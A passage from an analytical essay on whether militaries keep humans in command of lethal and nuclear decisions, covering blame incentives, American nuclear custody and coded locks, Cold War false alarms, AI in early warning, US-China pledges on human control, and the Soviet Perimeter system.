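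Elish's idea suggests an unwelcome reason why armies might keep humans in the loop. An operator who approves each attack gives superiors someone to blame, whether or not the operator had time to check anything. Armies could therefore keep requiring human approval throughout a war even if the operators made no real decisions.

### When blame keeps control and when it gives it away

The fear of punishment leads to opposite predictions, depending on whom an officer expects to be blamed. An officer who will take the blame for a machine's mistakes has a reason to keep the decision. An officer who can blame the machine has a reason to delegate, or to approve whatever it proposes. In a simple model, an officer who cares only about his own career delegates if

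e_m × q_m < e_h × q_h

where e_m and e_h are the chances that the machine and the human make a serious error, and q_m and q_h are the chances of punishment after each kind of error. Take the invented error rates from the Patriot example, 10 per cent for the machine and 6 per cent for the human, and suppose that the officer faces a 50 per cent chance of punishment for his own errors. Keeping the decision carries a 3 per cent risk of punishment. Delegating carries less than that if the chance of punishment for the machine's errors is below 30 per cent. An officer could then protect his career by handing the decision to a machine that makes more mistakes than he does.

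If superiors punished both kinds of error equally, delegating would carry a 5 per cent risk and the officer would keep control. The American bills of 2026 on human responsibility try to achieve roughly this. But equal punishment protects human command only while the machine is worse at the task. Once the machine's error rate fell below 6 per cent, the officer would have reason to delegate.

Approving the machine's proposals may be safer for an officer's career than either. Filler argues that AI can strengthen accountability because its logs record the information the system processed and the options it rejected. The logs would also record every time an officer overruled the system. If people died after he overruled it, investigators would have the written recommendation he ignored, but if they died after he followed it, he could say he trusted an approved system. Many officers would therefore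 learn to agree, and critics suspect that something similar contributed to the quick approval of targets in Gaza.

Filler calls such a system a "synthetic scapegoat", which lets leaders feel that the technology compelled a decision they made themselves. He thinks accountability gaps come from institutions' choices, not from the technology itself. If so, armies can close these gaps by punishing officers who approve without checking, but their response to the three attacks gives little sign that they would. Nobody lost a job over the Kabul attack, even though the team had eight hours to check and got it wrong.

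Both predictions could be true of the same army. The operator at the console can expect to be blamed for the system's failures, so he has good reason to want either real control or no part in the decision. The general who adopted the system is less likely to be blamed and has more to gain from speed. Since the general decides how much to delegate, the operator's fear of punishment may have little effect on that decision.

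### Punishment in a war for survival

All of this depends on someone being able and willing to punish officers. In a war for survival, defeat might destroy the government whose courts and promotion boards an officer fears, while victory might make that government unwilling to punish the people who saved it.

Defeated commanders may instead be tried in the enemy's courts. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented in Yamashita's case, objected that American forces had done all they could to destroy the general's control over his troops and had then condemned him for losing it. He thought this left the victors free to set whatever standard they liked. A commander who agreed would expect winning to protect him far more than obeying the law.

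In the earlier inequality, punishment counted against delegating, with a value of 1. Suppose instead that victory brings no punishment, defeat brings a penalty of 100 from the enemy, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected punishment is 50. If delegation raises the chance of victory by two percentage points, the expected punishment falls to 48, so fear of punishment now counts in favour of delegating, with a value of 2.

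The effect is weaker if leaders expect a negotiated peace that would leave their own courts in place. A commander who expects to lose might also control his forces tightly so that the victors have less to charge him with. Yamashita's fate could encourage that caution, since the judges held that he had a duty to control his troops, but it could also have the opposite effect, since the prosecution never had to prove that he knew of the crimes.

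Relief from command would still work during such a war, because a government can dismiss a general overnight. But a government that fears for its existence will mostly dismiss generals for losing. If the enemy is winning battles with machines, the government is most likely to dismiss the general who insisted on keeping humans in charge.

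## American nuclear weapons: always ready, never used without authority

A nuclear missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take ten. Yet the decision to use nuclear weapons still belongs to the president, so shortage of time alone has not been enough to push humans out of command. Officers' caution explains little of this, because for much of the Cold War the officers in charge of the weapons pressed hardest to have them ready to fire.

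### Three demands that conflict

Political leaders require that nuclear weapons always work when a proper order comes and never go off by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two demands the "always/never dilemma."

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, developed the idea in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that leaders wanted forces that could destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at any moment, even after a Soviet nuclear attack, but would never have a serious accident. He concluded that American commands "have been asked to do the impossible". He thought they had done better than anyone should have expected, though worse than the public knew. He attributed the failures to the limits of any large organisation, not to incompetence.

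Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, which is that civilians control nuclear weapons far more strictly than ordinary ones. This is separate from "never" because a law that let generals launch nuclear weapons would make their launches authorised but take the decision away from elected leaders. President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, told a secret meeting in 1958 that war is a political act and "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control".

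In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, put readiness ahead of control. It kept some B-52 bombers in the air at all times, armed with hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. These constant flights risked crashes. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Spain, and its four bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated, scattering plutonium over farmland.

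Two years later another B-52 crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Sagan explains that the bomber was there partly to watch the radar, so that headquarters could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If the bomber had hit the radar, headquarters might have mistaken the sudden loss of contact for a Soviet attack.

A coded lock helps prevent unauthorized use of a weapon but can also block authorized use. If the weapon works only with a code from higher headquarters, neither a thief nor a rebellious officer can use it, which serves both "never" and civilian control. But if an enemy destroys the headquarters before it sends the code, the weapon is unusable. Giving the code to more people reduces that risk but weakens the lock. Suppose each code holder has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack. With one holder, the weapons have a 50 per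 cent chance of being usable. With five, the chance rises to 97 per cent, but five people could now misuse the code or lose it.

### Civilian custody and coded locks

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which at first had physical custody of the bombs. Early bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion until someone inserted the core, and the commission kept the cores. When the armed forces asked for custody in 1948, President Harry Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb.

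During the 1950s the armed forces got most of what they had asked for, and by the end of the decade they held most of the nuclear stockpile. The Soviet Union now had its own bombs, and fetching cores from a civilian store seemed too slow, which was an early version of the speed argument. Designers also began to seal the core inside the weapon, so whoever held a bomb had a working one. Eisenhower had also authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that states which delegate in this way early in a crisis risk unintended escalation.

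Civilians then looked for a way to let soldiers keep the weapons without being able to use them. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO. These are locks inside the weapons that prevent arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. With the locks, an officer could again guard a bomb without being able to explode it, as when cores were stored separately.

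Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe, and for years Strategic Air Command kept permissive action links off its own weapons because its officers feared that a lock would fail, or that the people with the codes would be dead when the crews needed to launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the command had installed a similar lock on those missiles but kept the code set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, officers had reduced a control that civilians trusted to a formality, and no civilian noticed for years.

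The Navy went even longer without coded locks on its submarine missiles. Until the 1990s, a submarine's officers acting together could physically have launched the missiles without a code from outside. The Navy relied on procedures that required several people to agree, and on the character of its officers, because a submarine that needed a code but could not receive it could not retaliate.

### Who the cautious party was

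In American nuclear history, careful politicians have often restrained hasty soldiers, though sceptics of full delegation tend to picture the reverse. Feaver and Geers report that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them" before they took off. They explain the difference by what each side has to protect. An officer whose forces are about to be destroyed feels pressure to use them first, while a civilian leader might accept the loss of a base or a fleet to stop the war from growing.

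Launch under attack means firing one's own missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. Paul Davis, a RAND Corporation researcher who worked on nuclear forces at the Pentagon during the Cold War, writes in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019) that it was the default in practice, although policymakers had not intended it to be. If commanders and their planners prepare mainly for a fast launch, a president in a crisis may find that it is the only option anyone has rehearsed.

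This does not make the officers reckless, because political leaders had told them to be ready at every moment, and the officers would have had to answer for any failure to respond. Accountability, one of the sceptics' five restraints, therefore pushed them towards speed. An officer who must defeat an enemy army and bring his own troops home has different incentives, so the nuclear record does not establish that soldiers in general lean towards "always".

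Civilians did not reliably favor "never" either, since presidents approved the airborne alert and the advance authority for commanders. The president can also be the danger, so requiring a human decision is a weaker safeguard if only one person has to agree. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders about nuclear weapons unless he or the secretary of state had cleared them. Schlesinger later gave a milder account. Davis thinks no president should be able to order the first use of nuclear weapons without someone else's consent, and he quotes a former CIA director who described the launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

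Civilian custody, the locks and the alert rules came out of a long contest between institutions that distrusted one another and disagreed over which humans should decide to use the weapons. Strategic Air Command wanted its generals to be able to act, and the White House wanted to decide for itself. Neither would have gained anything by giving the decision to a computer, and a system that could launch without orders would have threatened both.

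### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at four American command posts showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. One was NORAD, the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for attacks on North America. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

The missiles were simulated, part of exercise data that had got into the live warning system during a test. Within about six minutes, officers established that the alarm was false, mainly by checking with the people who ran the satellites and radars, whose instruments had detected nothing.

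All four command posts saw the simulated attack because they got their data from the same computers at NORAD. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that the attack was real, as with the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003. After the NORAD incident, the Air Force built a separate test centre so that nobody would run a simulated attack on the live system again.

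The second alarm came in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Bomber crews at Strategic Air Command started their engines after screens showed missiles on the way. This time the cause was a failed 46-cent computer chip. To confirm that the lines were working, NORAD's equipment constantly sent the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

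Officers had two clues that the alarm was false. The satellites and radars again detected nothing, and the number of missiles on the screens jumped around in a way that no real attack would produce. Screens at one command post showed hundreds of missiles while those at another showed none. Three days later the same fault caused another alarm, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers then found the chip and changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack report.

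Neither alarm led to a decision by the president, but one may have come close. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, with a report of more than 200 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to decide on retaliation. He was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Historians disagree about which alarm this was.

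### Judgement, cross-checking and luck

People recognised each of these errors in time, but this is weaker evidence for human judgement than it may seem, because much of what they did was a routine check of one source against another, which a program could also have done. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the check helped. Suppose that the screens show a false attack on one night in 500, and that the satellites and radars together would miss one real attack in 1,000.

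| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | After the screens show an attack | After the sensors show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 83% | 0.5% |

On an ordinary night an officer can dismiss the alarm almost without checking, because false alarms are far more common than nuclear wars. In a severe crisis the same alarm means an attack is likely, and the estimated chance falls only if officers check the sensors and find no sign of one. How far it falls depends on how much they trust the sensors. If officers thought there was a one-in-five chance that the enemy had blinded the sensors, the chance of a real attack would still be about 50 per cent after the check.

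Relations with the Soviet Union were bad in 1979 and 1980, but nobody in Washington expected an attack when the false alarms came. The officers were lucky, because a false warning from a training tape would have been harder to dismiss during the Cuban missile crisis.

People sometimes judged warnings using knowledge that the instruments lacked. In October 1960 the new radar at Thule indicated a mass missile attack, but it had detected the moon rising over Norway. A senior officer at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also doubted his computers, partly because he expected a real attack to look different.

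It is hard to know how often people would get this right. Two senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, reported in 1980 that the warning system had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to confer about a possible attack. None led to a launch, but 147 successes in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. At about 100 alarms a year, that rate would mean two mistaken launches a year. The true rate must have been far lower, since forty years of alarms produced no launch, but nobody can say how much lower, and a mistaken launch would have left few people to study it.

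Cross-checking between independent sensors therefore deserves most of the credit, though human judgement was also useful. The argument for keeping humans in the decision is that they can notice when something makes no sense, even if no rule covers it. To do so, they need a few minutes and a source of information that does not share the computer's fault.

### Where AI enters

AI is entering the warning, planning and communications work that comes before a decision on whether to launch nuclear weapons, but nobody in the American government proposes to let AI launch them.

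Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could make false alarms rarer. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is really a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. Software could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment, and might have caught the faulty chip of 1980 in seconds.

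But AI could also remove the independence that made the cross-checks work. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants technology that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections that analysts would miss. If one model turned all the sources into a single assessment, an error in the model would affect everything the officers saw, as the exercise data did in 1979. Officers would still need access to the raw readings and enough practice to understand them. Agahi adds that AI may detect a launch correctly and still misjudge whether it is a threat, because that depends on politics. Engineers also cannot train or test a model on data from a real nuclear attack on the United States, because there has never been one.

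The evidence on how far AI has got in planning is mixed. In March 2026 the officer in charge of American nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission, because they help it to interpret huge streams of data. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, quotes him in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball fears that speed will weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. Oversight of the plans matters because a president who has six minutes to choose among three options depends heavily on the people or software that drew them up.

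Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which cares more about AI for intelligence, conventional operations and office work. For communications, the third area, they mention AI that helps protect nuclear command networks from hackers. Both accounts can be true, because a command can use AI to sort its intelligence, and so change what its officers know when they advise the president, without changing how it would carry out a launch order.

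Some specialists therefore think the usual promise to keep a human in the loop is too narrow. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams asks what human control means if leaders rely on assessments produced by AI, or if AI has shortened the time available so much that they cannot keep up without it. She wants every nuclear state to hold regular independent reviews of how its systems could fail. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) observes that most people imagine someone like Petrov in the loop, and argues that such a person does not eliminate the dangers of AI. Petrov doubted a system he knew was new and imperfect, but an officer would find it harder to doubt an AI that had been right for ten years.

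### What governments have ruled out

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch itself to warning and advice. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum also prohibited using AI to get round existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both documents are executive policy, which a president can change without asking Congress. A law would be harder to undo, and the Senate took up a nuclear provision in 2026.

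China was slower to commit. In September 2024 it declined to sign a non-binding declaration from a summit in Seoul that called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. On 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under "human control", a phrase from the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

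The Lima statement is narrower than the American policy because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning and advice on which a leader would base that decision. It also has no means of verification. Checking compliance would be harder than counting missiles, because an inspector could hardly prove what a rival's software will do in a war. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the statement did not come from any fear that either country was about to hand control to AI (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). The statement is therefore good evidence that neither government saw much use for automatic launch in 2024, but it does little to show that a promise would hold back a government that did.

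By late 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI more often but had not made the nuclear promise more precise. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists both but has no item on AI and nuclear use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though the two militaries agreed to speed up work on crisis communications.

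In November Donald Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is looser than the Lima wording. Bessent spoke of a human "being involved" in a major operation, which does not necessarily mean that a human makes the decision, and he did not define "major".

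China's account of Xi's remarks is more general. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, a statement that could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

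Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements must turn the broad principle into working safeguards. These might require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, or require that officers be able to see the raw data behind an AI assessment. Compliance would still be hard for other countries to verify, but each government could at least check its own.

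### Why human control has lasted here

A ship's crew accepts automatic fire because it has seconds to act and will probably lose the ship if it does nothing. A president with six minutes to decide also has little time, but the United States has paid for a nuclear force that does not have to launch immediately.

Ballistic-missile submarines carry more than half of the warheads on America's deployed long-range missiles, and an enemy cannot expect to find the submarines that are at sea. Even if an attack destroyed every missile silo, they could still retaliate hours or days later with hundreds of warheads. The six-minute deadline applies only to missiles in silos, which an attacker can target because they do not move. Davis argues that the president could reasonably delay a response to a surprise attack for many hours, and that launch under attack should no longer be the default.

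In the inequality for when a commander would delegate, this makes g, the gain from handing over the decision, very small. A machine would save only a few minutes, in an attack that might never come. L, the loss from an error, is as large as it could be, because nobody can recall a missile after launch and a mistaken attack would probably bring a real one in reply. The machine would face many more false alarms than attacks. If it handled about 100 serious alarms a year, as officers did around 1980, and mistook only one in 10,000 for an attack, it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a century.

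During the false alarms, the armed forces acted quickly, but mostly in ways they could reverse. Bomber crews started their engines and fighters took off because the engines could be switched off and the aircraft could turn back. Officers on duty could order these steps at once, but only the president could order an attack. Militaries could divide other decisions in the same way, letting machines prepare a response that only people may carry out. This division is imperfect because an enemy who sees bombers preparing for take-off may start preparing too.

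Survivable submarines protect human control only as long as they stay hidden and someone with authority is alive to give the order. The pressure to fire early would return if AI could track submarines, or if leaders in a war believed that waiting meant the end of the country. Davis imagines an adviser in such a crisis telling the president that the only real chance of national survival is to attack first, while the enemy's command might still be paralysed. The president could take that advice without breaking any promise about AI, because a human would have made the decision.

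The other weakness is that an attack could kill the leaders. Submarines do not solve this problem, because the president could die before giving an order. The United States responded with airborne command posts, a line of succession and, at times, authority for officers to act alone. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them within minutes, so they also built a system to ensure retaliation after their deaths.

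## The Soviet Perimeter system and its human crew

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The better evidence suggests that officers in a bunker would send the launch order after their leaders had died, although popular accounts describe a doomsday machine that would fire the Soviet arsenal by itself. Whether Perimeter is a case of humans staying in command depends on how much those officers could decide.

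### Why the Soviet Union built it

Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that in the late 1960s Soviet planners rejected the American option of launching on warning and decided to absorb an attack and then strike back. Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to launch on warning, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. But the plan worked only if someone survived to give the order and could still send it to the missiles.

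Communications were the weak point. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile tester who advised the defence ministry, calculated that after an all-out American strike the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. Two research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) includes Kalashnikov's account among its many interviews with former officials. General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, told Hines that planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would do unacceptable damage, but two of the three estimates were below that level.

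Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, said it was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a colleague as saying that it would "cool down all these hotheads". Leaders who knew that their country would retaliate even after their deaths could wait to see whether a warning was false, much as submarines allow an American president to wait. The men who built a doomsday system had an obvious interest in describing it as a safety device. Still, their account helps explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret even though a secret system cannot deter an enemy. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders without the enemy knowing about it.

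### From activation to launch

Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, described the system publicly in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. His account and later ones agree on most of the sequence.

1. **Activation.** In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. In a crisis, the top political and military leaders would hold a conference call and send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. It also authorised a reserve command post to act if the leaders were killed.
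2. **Sensing.** Instruments looked for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions. Other equipment checked whether the post could still reach the General Staff, the highest military headquarters.
3. **The crew's decision.** Duty officers would be waiting in concrete globes deep underground, according to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes. If the leaders had given permission, nuclear weapons had exploded and contact was lost, the officers could order a launch.
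4. **Command rockets.** Rockets carrying radio transmitters would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the launch codes. The missiles would then fire without any help from their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which launched and flew towards Kamchatka in the far east. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them. The test showed that the rockets worked, but not what officers would do in the third step if they believed their country had just been destroyed.

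Podvig notes that the preliminary command was not a launch order, so Soviet leaders might have sent it fairly readily. They kept their authority after sending it, because the reserve post could act only once it had lost contact with them, so in effect they delegated the launch decision only in the event of their deaths.

### The version without a crew

Soviet engineers also designed an automatic trigger that would have replaced the officers in the third step. Four of the officials Hines interviewed gave conflicting accounts of what happened to it.

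| Official | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | The automatic system exists and nobody needs to push a button, but it is switched on only in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser in the Communist Party's defence-industry department | Leaders could release control to automatic triggers, and the system worked by the early 1980s |
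| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the institute that designed the trigger | The Chief of the General Staff rejected it, and it "was never realized" |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on strategy to the Chief of the General Staff | The idea was rejected because it could start a nuclear war by accident |

Surikov gave the most detailed account. He said that his director and Oleg Baklanov, the party's senior official for the arms industry, approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became Chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin. Nine months before Surikov gave this account, Korobushin himself had told Hines that the automatic system existed.

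Surikov and Korobushin cannot both be right, and Surikov is easier to believe. He was describing the failure of his own design, which did him no credit. Korobushin had a reason to make the automatic system sound unstoppable, because he brought it up in answer to a question about an American nuclear plan, to show that the plan would have been futile.

A document from the time supports Surikov. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's defence-industry department, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He wanted leaders to switch it on in a crisis and tell the enemy they had done so. Podvig (2006) published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Belyakov would hardly have asked for a system the country already had, so Kataev's date is probably wrong for the automatic trigger. Kataev may have been thinking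 of the command rockets, since people use the name Dead Hand for both. The Soviet Union could still have adopted the trigger after 1985, but Podvig maintains that Perimeter has never had an automatic response.

The reason for the rejection is less certain than the rejection itself. Surikov gave no reason, but Danilevich said that an automatic system was "very dangerous because it can cause accidental nuclear war". Danilevich had advised Akhromeev since 1984, so he was well placed to know, but as a retired general he may also have wanted to present the General Staff as prudent.

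American civilians had often restrained their officers over nuclear weapons, but in this Soviet case the top officer, Akhromeev, stopped a project that a party official and the arms industry had approved. Hines found that the industry usually had more say than the General Staff over what the Soviet Union built, which makes the refusal more striking. Fear of an accident fits better than attachment to control, which explains little of the refusal because the trigger would have taken effect only after the leaders had died and had no authority left to protect.

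### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

Soviet officers had good reason to distrust automatic warnings. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the far east ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling headquarters. The simulated Chinese attack appeared as a real one at every higher command post, including the General Staff's. Officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

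The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Relations with the West were tense because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the early-warning satellites. His computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022).

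The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellites' visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later gave three main reasons:

- He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, even in a tense year.
- He expected a real American attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles.
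- The satellite system was new, and he knew that it gave false alarms.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, also showed nothing. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

Unlike a typical duty officer, Petrov worked mainly on improving the warning software (Russia Matters, *Nuclear Near Miss*, 2018), which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. An officer who knew the system only from its manual might have trusted it more. Armies that want sceptical people in the loop may therefore need to put engineers there, which few do.

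Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, since three more headquarters had to assess the alarm and would probably have recognised it as false. At worst, he argues, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions that never came. Korobushin described a faster procedure, in which leaders could order a launch once radar had confirmed an attack, about 14 minutes before the first impact. If he was right, a false alarm from both satellites and radars could have been much more dangerous than Podvig suggests. Even under that procedure, the 1983 alarm would not have led to a launch, because radar would not have confirmed an attack.

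Perimeter was not yet on duty that night, but even a fully automatic version would not have fired, because no nuclear weapon had exploded. An explosion is much harder to misidentify than a missile on a screen. The automatic trigger was therefore safer than one that launched on warning, but Akhromeev still rejected it.

### Could the crew really decide?

Soviet leaders believed that an American strike might kill them all, but they still did not leave retaliation to a machine. This looks like strong evidence that institutions can show restraint even when a state fears annihilation. The Soviet decision is more impressive than the American decision to keep humans in charge of a launch, because Soviet planners were preparing for a moment when their government would be gone and nobody would be left to punish them.

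As in the American case, delegating also offered little gain. A bunker crew could do nearly everything that the automatic trigger could, so Akhromeev could refuse the trigger without giving up retaliation. Danilevich added that mobile missiles and submarines could survive an attack, and that faster missiles and better warning left leaders more time to confer. A government without protected bunkers or hidden missiles might have decided differently.

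Soviet leaders also kept more discretion than they admitted. They publicly threatened to answer even a single American nuclear weapon with their full force. Danilevich told Hines that this was propaganda and that in reality "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". A state can gain from appearing to have an automatic response while its leaders still make the decision, so public threats of automatic retaliation are weak evidence that a machine controls the response.

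Other details suggest that the crew's role was close to a formality. Blair writes that the small team at the radio station only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. The leaders would have set the conditions for a launch in advance. By the time the crew had to act, it would have lost contact with the General Staff and known little beyond what the sensors showed. The person on duty might have been a 25-year-old junior officer, according to Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Thompson (2009) points out that soldiers train to follow checklists. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, and Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

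His doubt shows both the benefit and the drawback of relying on a human. Suppose a crew would follow the checklist only half the time. If it cannot tell a real attack from an accident, its hesitation halves the chance of a mistaken launch but also halves the chance of retaliation. The crew improves on the machine only if it refuses to launch more often when there is no attack than when there is one, which requires information that the sensors do not provide. Petrov had such information because he knew the software's weaknesses and could compare its alarm with a picture. A crew cut off underground would have had much less information.

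Checking two conditions might not have helped much, because one event could meet both. A single nuclear weapon that exploded in Moscow by accident during a crisis could kill the leaders and set off the sensors. The designers could have guarded against this by requiring signs of many explosions, and Danilevich spoke of a "massive hit". But according to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have let a single explosion pass as an accident, and that kind of restraint is hard to write into a checklist.

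With a human crew, the missiles would stay in their silos unless someone sent the order, so even badly informed officers would have prevented a launch if they froze, argued or died. The automatic trigger would have launched the missiles unless someone stopped it.

There is also some evidence that Soviet officers did not simply obey orders. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty rocket force command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. This is encouraging, but it happened in peacetime and the order was only to raise readiness. Podvig thinks someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the whole situation before a Perimeter launch, though he accepts that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the crew had.

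Perimeter is therefore good evidence that officers will resist letting a machine take the final step in starting a nuclear strike, but much weaker evidence that the people who take that step instead will be able to use their judgement.

### What remains of the system

Perimeter probably still exists. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's rocket forces, said that it was working and "has even been improved", according to Warrior Maven. He also warned that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time the system was used. He did not describe the improvements, which could be anything from new radios to a smaller role for the crew.

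Russia has also raised the readiness of its nuclear command. On 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, President Vladimir Putin ordered a special regime of combat duty. Russian Life (2025) reports that the nuclear forces' command centres have worked under it ever since. Officers can raise the centres' readiness without issuing the preliminary command, so the higher readiness does not mean that Perimeter is switched on.

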